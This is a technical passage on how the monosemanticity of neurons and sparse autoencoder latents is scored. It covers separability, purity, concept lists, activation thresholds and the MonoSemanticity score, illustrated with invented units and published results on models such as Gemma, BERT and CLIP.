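Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that a neuron shared by several concepts, like Unit C, may still count as monosemantic if it fires at clearly different strengths for different concepts. Counting shared neurons misses this distinction because it treats them all alike, so they propose a separability score that compares entire distributions of activations.

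To compute it, the scorer first estimates a distribution fᵢ of the unit's activations for each of the k concepts. Averaging these distributions with equal weights gives a mixture, M. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then

JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(fᵢ)

where H is entropy, this time of the activations and not the labels. H(M) is the uncertainty about the unit's activation if one doesn't know the concept, and the second term is the average uncertainty that remains if one does. The divergence is 0 if all the distributions are the same and log₂ k if none of them overlap. Taking the square root turns it into a distance, which is then scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

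separability = √(JSD / log₂ k)

A layer's score is the average over its units.

The invented Unit A has an activation of 1 on 20% of sport texts and 0 on everything else. If zeros count as activations, the mixture is 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, and its entropy is 0.286 bits. The entropy is 0.722 bits for sport and 0 for each of the other three concepts, so the average is 0.180 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.106 bits, and Unit A's separability is √(0.106/2) = 0.230.

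| Unit | Entropy of the mixture | Average entropy within topics | JSD | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.286 | 0.180 | 0.106 | 0.230 |
| B | 0.566 | 0.357 | 0.209 | 0.323 |
| C | 2.000 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 |

This ranking reverses the ranking by purity. Unit C has a different activation for each topic, so its four distributions don't overlap. Unit B scores higher than Unit A because it fires on more texts and its two activation strengths distinguish sport from cooking.

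The reversal occurs because separability depends on how much a unit's activation reveals about the concept. If the concepts are equally common, the divergence equals the mutual information between activation and concept, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The square of the separability is therefore the share of the uncertainty about the concept that knowing the activation removes. This share is 100% for Unit C but only 5% for Unit A, which is inactive on most texts and whose inactivity reveals little about the concept.

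Selectivity and information can move in opposite directions in real networks too. Morcos and colleagues compared image classifiers trained with and without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Units in the normalised networks had lower class selectivity but higher mutual information with the class. The normalised networks would therefore score as less monosemantic on the selectivity index, but probably as more monosemantic on a measure of separability.

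Whether it is reasonable to call Unit C monosemantic depends on what the score is for. Someone could suppress sport without affecting the other topics by changing Unit C only when its activation is near 1. Fereidouni and colleagues have this kind of use in mind, and report that concepts are easier to suppress selectively in layers with higher separability. But Unit C still responds to four topics, and if it were an SAE latent, it would add the same direction to the reconstruction for all four, in different amounts. Separability is better described as a measure of how well a unit's activation identifies the concept, which is possible even when the unit has more than one meaning.

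### Results for Gemma and DeepSeek

Fereidouni and colleagues scored neurons and SAE latents in Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B and in an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Their five datasets have labels for word class (4 labels), news topic (AG News, 4), emotion (6), type of encyclopedia entry (DBpedia, 14) and type of named entity (7). "Active" in the table is the average number of latents that fire at a time.

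| Units | Word class | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma neurons | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| Gemma SAE, 16k latents, 285 active | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| Gemma SAE, 16k latents, 116 active | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| Gemma SAE, 65k latents, 197 active | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
| Gemma SAE, 65k latents, 93 active | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
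| DeepSeek neurons | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek SAE | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Every SAE scores higher than the neurons of the same model on every dataset. Among SAEs of the same size, the one with fewer active latents always scores higher. The researchers also conclude that larger dictionaries improve separability, but the evidence is weaker. Their main comparison is between a small dictionary with 116 active latents and a large one with 93, so both size and sparsity differ. The large dictionary with 197 active latents scores lower than the small one with 116 on three of the five datasets.

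### The one-concept rule

The scores above include a rule from Fereidouni and colleagues that sets a unit's separability to 1, without applying the formula, if all of its activations belong to a single concept. The rule raises Unit A from 0.230 to 1.0, level with Unit C, and leaves Unit B last at 0.323.

The rule fits the ordinary idea of a monosemantic unit, since Unit A fires only on sport. But if Unit A also fired on just one of the 250 cooking texts, the rule would no longer apply and the unit's separability would drop sharply, from 1.0 to 0.224. The rule also doesn't account for coverage, so a latent that fires on one sport text in the whole dataset gets the same score as one that fires on all of them.

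This could favour SAEs, because latents fire rarely while ordinary neurons are active on almost every input. A latent that fires only once always gets a score of 1. If a latent fires on two DBpedia texts chosen at random, they have a 1 in 14 chance of sharing a label, and with three texts the chance is 1 in 196. Coincidence therefore matters only for latents that fire a few times, but a latent like Unit A, which has a real but weak connection to one concept, benefits at any firing rate.

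The rule could in principle account for the whole difference between neurons and latents. Suppose the rule gives some latents a score of 1 and the rest average 0.405 on DBpedia, the same as Gemma's neurons. The smaller SAE would then average 0.621 if 36% of its latents fell under the rule, and the larger SAE would average 0.680 if 46% did. Fereidouni and colleagues report only the averages, so the actual shares are unknown. Sparser SAEs score higher, but this might be because their latents represent concepts more cleanly or because more of them fall under the rule.

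The results for Emotions are some evidence that the rule isn't the whole explanation. Emotions is the smallest dataset, with 16,000 training texts, so latents should be most likely to fire for only one concept by chance there. Yet the two Gemma SAEs in the main comparison gain least on it. However, the DeepSeek SAE gains a lot on Emotions, and emotions may just be harder to separate in Gemma.

### Zeros and silent units

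How much the rule matters also depends on whether zeros count as activations, which Fereidouni and colleagues do not specify. Their appendix describes smoothed histograms with 2,048 bins and a filter that excludes latents firing on fewer than 10% of a concept's inputs, but only for their experiments on suppressing concepts.

The published averages narrow down the possibilities. If zeros count, a latent that fires on a share p of the DBpedia texts can't have a separability above about 1.2√p without the rule, because it reveals so little when it is silent. In the smaller SAE, 116 of about 16,000 latents fire at a time, so p averages 0.7% and the average separability could be at most about 0.10. To reach the reported 0.621, at least 55% of the latents would have to get their score from the rule. The corresponding figure for the larger SAE is about 65%. (This assumes that each text contributes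 the activations at one token, and that about as many latents fire on these texts as usual.)

It seems more likely that zeros were left out. The activations plotted for example latents all lie well above zero, and the researchers describe activations as roughly bell-shaped, which would be odd for a latent whose most common value was zero. Leaving out zeros would also give the rule an obvious purpose, because a latent that fires for only one concept would then have only one distribution and nothing to compare it with.

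Without zeros, the invented units get quite different scores. Unit B has only two distributions, for sport and cooking, and they don't overlap. Its separability is 0.707 if the scorer still divides by log₂ 4, and 1.0 if it counts only the two topics on which the unit fires. In the second case, all three units have a perfect score.

Leaving out zeros also discards information about how often a unit fires for each concept. If a latent fires at strength 1 on 240 sport texts and two cooking texts, its purity is 0.99, but its separability is 0 because the two distributions are identical. Without the two cooking texts, the rule would give it a score of 1.

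Rarely firing latents can then score well even if the rule doesn't apply. If a latent fires on one text from each of four topics, at slightly different strengths, the four distributions don't overlap and its separability is 1.0. Smoothing the distributions would reduce this advantage, but a neuron active on thousands of texts per concept doesn't have it at all.

Latents that never fire on the dataset need a separate convention, because their distributions are identical (giving a separability of 0) if zeros count and undefined if they don't. Other scores handle such units differently. Jermyn and colleagues add a tiny constant to the denominator of the response ratio, so a neuron that never fires scores 0. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, also assign 0 to a latent with an empty firing set, but average only the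 non-zero scores. *Beyond the Hard Budget* averages purity over active latents only.

The choice of how to score silent latents can easily matter as much as the differences researchers report. Suppose 20% of an SAE's latents are silent and the others have an average separability of 0.60. The layer scores 0.48 if silent latents count as 0, 0.60 if they are left out, and 0.68 if they count as 1 under the one-concept rule. This 0.20 range is almost as large as the gap between Gemma's neurons and its smaller SAE on DBpedia.

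## How the concept list and the activation threshold change a score

The purity scores above used a list of four topics and counted any activation above zero as firing. Changing either the list or the threshold can reverse the ranking of the same three units.

### Coarser and finer lists

A two-label list for the 1,000 invented texts might group sport and cooking as "leisure", and politics and science as "public affairs". An eight-label list would use the subtopics.

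| Concept list | Purity: A | Purity: B | Purity: C | F1: A | F1: B | F1: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Four topics | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.343 | 0.400 |
| Eight subtopics | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.286 | 0.533 | 0.222 |

With two labels, Units A and B both have perfect purity, because football and baking both count as leisure. With eight labels, Unit B has higher purity than Unit A, because 60% of Unit B's texts are about football, while Unit A's are split evenly between football and tennis. Rankings by F1 are no more stable than rankings by purity, with Unit C going from first place to last.

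Merging labels can never lower a unit's purity, since the merged label covers at least as much of the firing set as the largest label it replaces. Anyone can therefore raise purity by shortening the list. A partial remedy is to correct for chance. If k labels are equally common, a unit that fires at random has a purity of about 1/k, and

corrected purity = (purity − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect unit. Unit C then scores 0 on all three lists, which seems right for a unit that fires on every text. But the correction doesn't stop Units A and B from changing places. Unit A falls from 1.0 with four labels to 0.43 with eight, while Unit B rises from 0.47 to 0.54.

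The intended use, not the units themselves, should determine how detailed the concept list is. Firing on both football and tennis should lower Unit A's score if the goal is to detect tennis, but not if the goal is to detect sport. The level of detail also matters when comparing dictionaries of different sizes, because larger dictionaries tend to have narrower latents. If the list has one entry for base64, a latent for all base64 text and a latent for base64 digits would score as equally pure. If it has separate entries for letters and digits, the narrower latent would score higher.

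### Missing labels and labels of the wrong kind

An incomplete concept list can make a unit look more or less monosemantic than it is. If cooking isn't on the list, the 40 baking texts in Unit B's firing set have no label. If the scorer drops unlabelled texts, Unit B's purity rises from 0.6 to 1.0, and its second meaning disappears from the results. If the scorer keeps them, Unit B's purity stays at 0.6, but a unit that fires only on cooking would score 0.

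A label can also be too narrow or too broad. Bricken and colleagues wrote automatic tests for four of their concepts, including DNA sequences and base64. Their DNA test accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G, but the latent also fired on sequences with spaces in them. When the researchers read examples where the latent and the test disagreed, all but two were DNA that the test had missed. The base64 test was too broad because it accepted hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. Its correlation with the base64 latent was only 0.38, compared with 0.8 for DNA. In both cases the score understated how well the latent matched its concept, which the researchers found by reading the disagreements.

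A more basic problem is that the list may contain the wrong kind of concept. A neuron that fires on "bank" in both "investment bank" and "river bank" matches two concepts if the list consists of word senses, but only one if it consists of words. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how often this confusion arises by using 407 words with several meanings and comparing neuron activations at the target word in pairs of sentences. Some pairs used the same word in different senses, and others different words with the same sense. In all nine language models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made the activations more alike than sharing a meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

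On these sentences, about 57% of the input pairs that activated neurons labelled polysemantic had a word in common. This figure counts pairs, not wrongly labelled neurons. After a correction for word detection, 10.4% of the neurons labelled polysemantic in GPT-2 lost that label, averaged over layers. The true share could be higher, because the correction adjusts only for the 50 neurons that track each word best. But the sentences were also full of ambiguous words, which would raise the measured share.

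Ait Hou and Hwa also report that 18–36% of active SAE latents respond about equally to both senses of a word. Their main example, a GPT-2 latent, is less convincing than the neuron results. It responds this way to 232 different words, including "church", "kick" and "cell", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form, but a latent that fires on so many unrelated words is a poor word detector and might have no clear meaning. Responding equally to both senses of "bank" is evidence that a unit detects the word only if the unit also distinguishes "bank" from other words.

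### Counting the neurons that classes share

The choice of labels also affects scores for a whole layer. Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation for each class in a dataset. They then measured the overlap between these sets by dividing the number of neurons that appeared in every set by the number that appeared in at least one. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap was about 9% for the 14 DBpedia classes and about 38% for the four word classes (noun, verb, adjective and adverb).

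The overlap depends on the number of classes, which also differs here, so the scores don't show that the model separates encyclopedia topics four times as well as word classes. Suppose 57 of each class's 80 neurons are common to all classes and the other 23 are unique to that class. With four classes, the overlap is 57/(57 + 4 × 23), or 38%. With 14 classes, it is 57/(57 + 14 × 23), or 15%, although each class still shares 57 neurons with the others. In practice, adding classes would probably also shrink the common set.

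The researchers repeated the analysis with a different selection rule, called top-p, in which a larger p admits more neurons. These are the results for the model's own neurons and for the larger SAE:

| Dataset | Classes | Neurons, p = 0.6 | Neurons, p = 0.9 | SAE, p = 0.6 | SAE, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word class | 4 | 42% | 52% | 13% | 17% |
| AG News | 4 | 31% | 40% | 8% | 14% |
| Emotions | 6 | 37% | 45% | 7% | 11% |
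| Named entities | 7 | 24% | 34% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 12% | 21% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Overlap depends on the kind of label as well as the number of classes. Word class and AG News both have four labels but differ by about 11 percentage points, and Emotions has more overlap than AG News despite having two more classes. Changing the selection rule nearly doubles the overlap for DBpedia, but the SAE has less overlap than the neurons in every row. Comparing two models on the same dataset with the same rule is therefore much safer than interpreting a single percentage.

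Selecting neurons by mean activation creates another problem, because a neuron that is highly active on everything will be in every class's set. If the three invented units were a layer and the scorer selected only the most active unit for each topic, it would select Unit C all four times and the overlap would be 100%. Subtracting each unit's overall mean first would reduce this effect.

### Logical combinations of labels

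A combination of labels may fit a unit that no single label fits. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) search for formulas that join labels with AND, OR and NOT. They start with the labels that have the highest IoU with the unit, extend each with one more label in every permitted way, keep the ten best formulas, and repeat up to a maximum length. In the last convolutional layer of an image network trained to recognise scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one label to 0.099 with up to ten labels.

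The longer formulas corrected some misleading names. One unit's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-label formula covered baseball fields, tennis courts and several other sports grounds, and had an IoU of 0.17. Another unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks like a random mixture. The images showed that the unit detected vertical rails, a concept that wasn't on the list. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged 31% to be polysemantic. Another 22%, like the rails unit, had a coherent visual pattern but labels with no obvious connection.

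Combining concepts makes up for a list that is too fine, but it doesn't determine whether a unit has one meaning. With the eight subtopics, Unit A's best formula is "football OR tennis", which raises its IoU from 0.167 to 0.2. Unit B's is "football OR baking", which raises its IoU from 0.364 to 0.4. Both formulas have a purity of 1.0, so a person has to judge that tennis is closer to football than baking is. Unit C gets a perfect IoU by joining all eight subtopics with OR.

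Long formulas also make it easier to fit a unit that has no real connection to the concepts. Adding a non-overlapping label with OR raises the IoU whenever

(inputs with the new label that activate the unit) / (inputs with it that don't) > current IoU

If the IoU is 0.05, adding a new label raises it if the unit fires on more than about one in 21 of that label's pixels. This is nearly ten times the unit's overall firing rate, because Mu and Andreas kept Network Dissection's threshold, which has each unit fire on 0.5% of all pixels. But with more than 1,000 labels to choose from, some will probably exceed one in 21 by chance.

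La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, note that the maximum IoU would approach 1 if formulas could have any length. This is only possible if the labels are detailed enough to tell the inputs apart. No formula over the eight subtopics can raise Unit A's IoU above 0.2, because no label distinguishes the 50 sport texts that activate it from the 200 that don't.

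They also developed an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length. With overlapping labels and at most three labels per formula, the usual search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. The loss in IoU was small (0.073 against 0.077, on average, in the first network), but the wording of a formula could be misleading. For example, "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room" suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains none, so that part of the explanation was untested.

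La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, ran a formula search on networks with random weights and got formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey". A formula deserves attention only if it fits clearly better than those the same search finds in an untrained network. Its IoU should also be similar on inputs that the search didn't use.

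### Choosing an activation threshold

Raising the threshold changes the scores just as much as changing the labels. With the four topics, counting only activations above 2 raises Unit B's purity from 0.6 to 1.0, because its baking activations have a strength of 1. Unit A has no activations above 2, so it has no score. With a threshold of 3, Unit B has no score either, and Unit C activates on all the cooking texts and nothing else, so its purity and coverage are both 1.0.

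Researchers usually set the threshold by one of four rules. The table shows the purity each rule gives, with the size of the firing set in brackets.

| Rule | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation above zero | 1.0 (50) | 0.6 (100) | 0.25 (1,000) |
| The 50 strongest activations (top-k) | 1.0 (50) | 1.0 (50) | 1.0 (50) |
| The strongest 10% of inputs (quantile) | 1.0 (50) | 0.6 (100) | 1.0 (100) |
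| Above the unit's own mean | 1.0 (50) | 0.6 (100) | 0.5 (500) |

Counting every activation above zero is the natural rule for SAE latents and for neurons that replace negative values with zero. It needs no tuning and leaves out no activation that could affect the model. But it gives the weakest activation the same weight as the strongest, and it is useless for units that are never at zero. Fereidouni and colleagues applied it to SAE latents but not to the model's own neurons, because those are all active on every input.

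Top-k takes little compute, gives every unit the same sample size, and gives a person a manageable number of examples to read. But the top 50 inputs include every input on which Unit A fires and only 5% of those on which Unit C fires, and the share covered shrinks as the dataset grows.

A quantile threshold avoids that last problem and works for units on any scale, so it suits comparisons between ordinary neurons. However, it assumes that every unit should fire equally often. Unit A has fewer than 100 activations, so the scorer must either include texts that don't activate it or, as in the table, accept a smaller firing set.

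For neurons that never reach zero, the threshold can also be set at the unit's own mean activation. When a unit rarely fires, its mean is so close to zero that this is almost the same as counting every activation. Unit C's mean is 2.5, which leaves only science and cooking above the threshold.

Instead of raising the threshold, a scorer can weight activations by strength, as Lim and colleagues did for entropy. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports purity with and without weighting for SAEs trained on image models, using the 1,000 ImageNet classes as labels. For one SAE, the average purity was 0.152 without weighting and 0.331 with it. Weighting can also change which SAE scores highest. Among the SAEs with ordinary training, the highest unweighted purity was 0.340, and another SAE had 0.287. With weighting, the second SAE scored higher, at 0.445 compared with 0.400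 for the first.

### What the strongest examples leave out

A researcher who looks only at the strongest activations will often overestimate how monosemantic a unit is. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a latent for which the five images that activate it most strongly are all of polar bears or ice. Its weaker activations include sport and food, yet it ranked 426th of 8,192 on their measure of monosemanticity, in the top 6%. Another latent, ranked 392nd, fires most strongly on surgeons and operating rooms, but its weaker activations include shoes, X-rays and soccer. These examples don't indicate how common the pattern is, because the authors chose them to show what their training method improves.

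Bricken and colleagues noticed that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples, so they divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and had a person score samples from each one. Samples from the stronger intervals fitted the interpretations better. For the Arabic-script latent, 25% of tokens were Arabic where the latent was barely active, and 98% were Arabic where its activation exceeded 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic in the training data, so the weak activations still carry some information about the concept.

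In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, stronger activations have larger effects on the output, so misinterpreting them matters more. This is a good reason to give weak activations less weight, but not to ignore them, particularly if someone intends to use the unit as a detector that triggers on any activation above zero.

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model, in each of four datasets. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.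 Each set suggested a clear but unrelated interpretation. The neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

They also tested random directions, which one would not expect to represent concepts. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 82% of random directions and 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The samples were small (25 neurons and 33 directions), but the result is still a strong warning against treating such a pattern as proof that a neuron represents a concept. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains sentences that resemble one another.

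Pooling the datasets might not reveal the problem. For 62% of the comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap. In those cases, the ten sentences with the highest activations in the combined data would all come from one dataset, and the pattern in the other would be missed. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets separately.

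La Rosa and colleagues sorted the non-zero activations of each unit in an image network into five ranges and found the best three-label formula for each range. About 85% of the units they inspected had unrelated labels in at least one range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found using only the strongest activations. Both figures depend on subjective judgement, and part of the increase comes from checking more ranges. If each range had an independent 31% chance of showing unrelated concepts, 84% of units would show them in at least one. The result therefore shows that a unit with related labels in one range often has unrelated labels in another, but not that weaker activations are more mixed than strong ones.

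A unit can receive different labels at different activation strengths and still respond to one concept. One unit responded to streets at all strengths, but in increasingly specific settings as activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges, which are much harder to describe as one concept.

The same study shows why purity needs a comparison with chance. Formulas in the lowest range had an average purity of 0.54 and an IoU of 0.27, compared with 0.22 and 0.09 in the highest range. But 93% of the formulas in the lowest range were the kind that untrained networks also produce. Colours such as black and grey cover so much of the images that a formula made of them can score well without describing anything the unit has learned.

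In a network whose units could also have negative activations, these uninformative formulas were most common in the middle range, close to zero, and made up only 5% of the formulas in the lowest range. Strongly negative activations may therefore correspond to concepts too, and a threshold that keeps only high values would miss them.

### Sweeping both choices

No concept list or activation threshold is right for every purpose, so a scorer should vary both and report how the score changes. A reasonable routine has six steps.

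1. Write down the lists and thresholds before scoring any units. Use at least three lists that differ only in their level of detail, with the middle one matching the intended use.
2. On a separate part of the data, read some inputs where the unit and its label disagree. Add missing concepts and correct labels that are too strict or too broad.
3. Divide the range from zero to the unit's maximum activation into about ten equal intervals, and include negative values if the unit has them.
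4. For every combination of list and threshold, record the purity, the coverage, the size of the firing set and the winning label.
5. Shuffle the labels among the inputs and repeat the calculation to find the chance level. For logical formulas, also run the search on an untrained network.
6. Repeat everything on a second dataset, and report the two sets of results separately.

For the invented units, four thresholds are enough to capture every change in purity. A dash means that the unit is silent.

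| Unit | Concept list | Above 0 | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | two labels | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| A | four topics | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| A | eight subtopics | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| B | two labels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| B | four topics | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| B | eight subtopics | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| C | two labels | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | four topics | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
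| C | eight subtopics | 0.125 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Unit A has a higher purity than Unit B in only one cell, with four topics and a threshold of zero. Any claim that Unit A is more monosemantic should therefore specify that list and threshold. The narrower claim that Unit B fires only on football above a threshold of 1 is much more secure, because it holds whichever list the scorer uses. At that threshold, Unit B still misses 65 of the 125 football texts.

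Raising the threshold doesn't always raise purity. In unit C's first row, purity rises from 0.5 to 0.67 when the sport texts drop out, then falls back to 0.5 when the politics texts drop out too.

Recording the winning label matters because a unit's purity can stay the same while its topic changes. If the scorer treats each activation strength separately instead of counting everything above a threshold, Unit B has a purity of 1.0 at both of its strengths, but its label is baking at strength 1 and football at strength 3. Unit C has a purity of 1.0 for a different topic at each of its four strengths. Unit A also has a purity of 1.0 at every strength, and only the labels show that its topic, unlike those of the other two, never changes.

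If only one score is reported, it should be calculated at the activation threshold that will be used in practice. The score is 81% for a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the Arabic-script latent is active at all, and 98% for a monitor that raises one only when the activation exceeds 5. However, the second monitor will miss any Arabic text on which the latent's activation is 5 or below.

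## Scoring the similarity of the inputs that activate a unit

All the scores described so far depend on labels chosen in advance. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how similar the inputs that activate a unit are to one another, assuming that inputs with a shared meaning look alike. A unit can then score well for a concept that no list of labels contains, such as the vertical rails that Mu and Andreas found. The choice of similarity measure still matters a great deal.

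### The MonoSemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) applies this idea to image models. Its MonoSemanticity score (MS) uses an encoder, a pretrained model that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content should get embeddings that point in similar directions.

1. For every pair of images, compute the cosine similarity s of their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
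2. Rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Write ãₙ for the rescaled activation on image n.
3. Give each pair the weight ãₙãₘ, which is large only if the unit is strongly active on both images.
4. Take the weighted average of the similarities:

MS = Σ ãₙ ãₘ sₙₘ / Σ ãₙ ãₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. The researchers preferred weights to a fixed number of top images because units differ in how specialised they are.

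The same arithmetic applies to the invented units, even though they fire on texts. Suppose an encoder gives a similarity of 0.8 to two texts from the same subtopic, 0.5 to texts from different subtopics of one topic (such as football and tennis), and 0.1 to texts from different topics (such as football and baking). Unit A's 50 texts form 1,225 pairs, all with a weight of 1. In 600 pairs, both texts are from the same subtopic, and the other 625 match a football text with a tennis text, so the unit's MS is (600 × 0.8 + 625 × 0.5)/1,225, or 0.65.

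Unit B's baking activations are a third as strong as its football activations, which gives these weights:

| Pairs | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football–football | 1,770 | 1 | 1,770 | 0.8 |
| Football–baking | 2,400 | 1/3 | 800 | 0.1 |
| Baking–baking | 780 | 1/9 | 87 | 0.8 |

The weighted average is 0.59, not far below Unit A's. With equal weights it would be 0.46.

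Unit C scores 0.31. Its lowest activation is 1, on the sport texts, so rescaling sets their activations to zero and removes them from the score. The average similarity among all 1,000 texts is 0.24, roughly what a unit that fired at random would score.

### Two versions of the formula

The formula in the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* divides by the number of pairs in the dataset, including those on which the unit is inactive, instead of by the summed weights. This reverses the ranking of the invented units.

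| Unit | Divided by summed weights | Divided by all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.0016 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.0031 |
| C | 0.31 | 0.078 |

Dividing by the number of all pairs gives a score that rises mainly with how often a unit fires. The version published at NeurIPS divides by the sum of the weights instead, as does the restatement by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues.

The preprint's results also fit only the weighted formula. It reports latents with a score of 1.00, which the printed formula could produce only if every image in the dataset activated the latent at full strength and had the same embedding. The mistake therefore seems to be in the printed equation, not the experiments, but anyone who implements the score from the preprint will get the wrong numbers.

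### Agreement with human judgments

Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgment with 1,000 questions. Each question showed two grids, each with the 16 images that most strongly activated one of two units. Participants chose the grid whose images looked more similar and more focused on one thing. Three people from a pool of 71 Mechanical Turk crowd workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

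In the NeurIPS version, people agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was barely above chance (56.6%) when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 and rose to 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The preprint's main text gives lower figures (79.0% overall, rising from 55.7% to 93.5%), but its appendix table matches the NeurIPS figures.

The overall figure weights all score differences from 0 to 0.9 equally, but most comparisons in practice involve smaller differences. In one of the better SAEs, the latents' scores averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Two latents picked at random from it would typically differ by about 0.2, and agreement at that difference was around 70%.

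The study is good evidence that the encoder's measure of similarity matches people's judgments. It is weaker evidence about monosemanticity, because participants saw only the texts that activated each unit most strongly. For Unit B, those would not have included the baking texts.

### Computing the score without comparing every pair

A dataset of 50,000 images contains 1.25 billion pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a way to get exactly the same score from three running totals. If hₙ is the embedding of image n scaled to a length of 1, the totals for a unit are:

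- u = Σ ãₙ
- v = Σ ãₙ²
- w = Σ ãₙ hₙ, which is a vector

Squaring u produces the product ãₙãₘ twice for every pair, plus the square of each activation. Subtracting v removes the squares, so u² − v is twice the total weight. The squared length of w works the same way, except that each product comes multiplied by the similarity of the two images. An image's similarity to itself is 1, so subtracting v again removes the unwanted terms. The factors of two cancel, which leaves

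MS = (|w|² − v) / (u² − v)

For Unit A, u and v are both 50 and |w|² is 1,635, so the score is 1,585/2,450, or 0.65 as before. On 50,000 images, the pairwise method took 18.8 minutes and the new method took 0.9 seconds, which is fast enough to use the score as a training objective.

In the formula, v is negligible for a unit that fires on many images, so MS is the squared length of the weighted average embedding. Embeddings that point in different directions largely cancel, so their average is short.

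### Units that fire very often or very rarely

The rescaling step puts ordinary neurons at a disadvantage. A latent is zero on most images, so those images get no weight. An ordinary neuron can be positive or negative, so after rescaling its usual value is near the middle of the range. For example, a neuron might reach 1 on 50 images of parrots and stay near 0.5 on the other 49,950 images in the dataset. It distinguishes parrots perfectly, but pairs of parrots account for only about four millionths of the total weight, so its score is almost the same as the average similarity of the whole dataset.

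Something like this probably happened to the neurons of CLIP, the model Pach and colleagues studied most closely. The neurons' scores averaged 0.0135 in each of the five layers tested, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. Scores this uniform can contain hardly any information about what individual neurons respond to. SAE latents averaged between 0.03 and 0.23 in the same layers. The researchers conclude that SAEs separate concepts better, and their sample images support this. For example, the images for one neuron show that it responds to both cellphones and rulers. But the gap in scores is poor evidence of how much better SAEs are, since almost any neuron that is never inactive would score about 0.01.

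At the other extreme, a latent that fires on very few images can get almost any score. The widest SAE for CLIP's last layer had 49,152 latents, of which about 20 fired on each image. Over 50,000 validation images, each latent fired on an average of 20 images, so many must have fired on only a few. If a latent fires on two nearly identical photographs and nothing else, its MS is close to 1. This may explain why the best latents reached 1.00 in the widest SAEs while the worst fell to about −0.1. Like a purity score, the MS should be reported with the number of images on which the unit fired.

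### How the encoder changes the score

MS also depends heavily on which encoder measures the similarity. Pach and colleagues mostly used DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, and repeated the analysis with a small version of CLIP. These are the average scores for units in the last layer of the larger CLIP model, with SAEs four times as wide as the layer. (A Matryoshka SAE learns a nested dictionary, in which the first few latents must give a rough reconstruction by themselves.)

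| Units | MS with DINOv2 | MS with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.23 | 0.62 |

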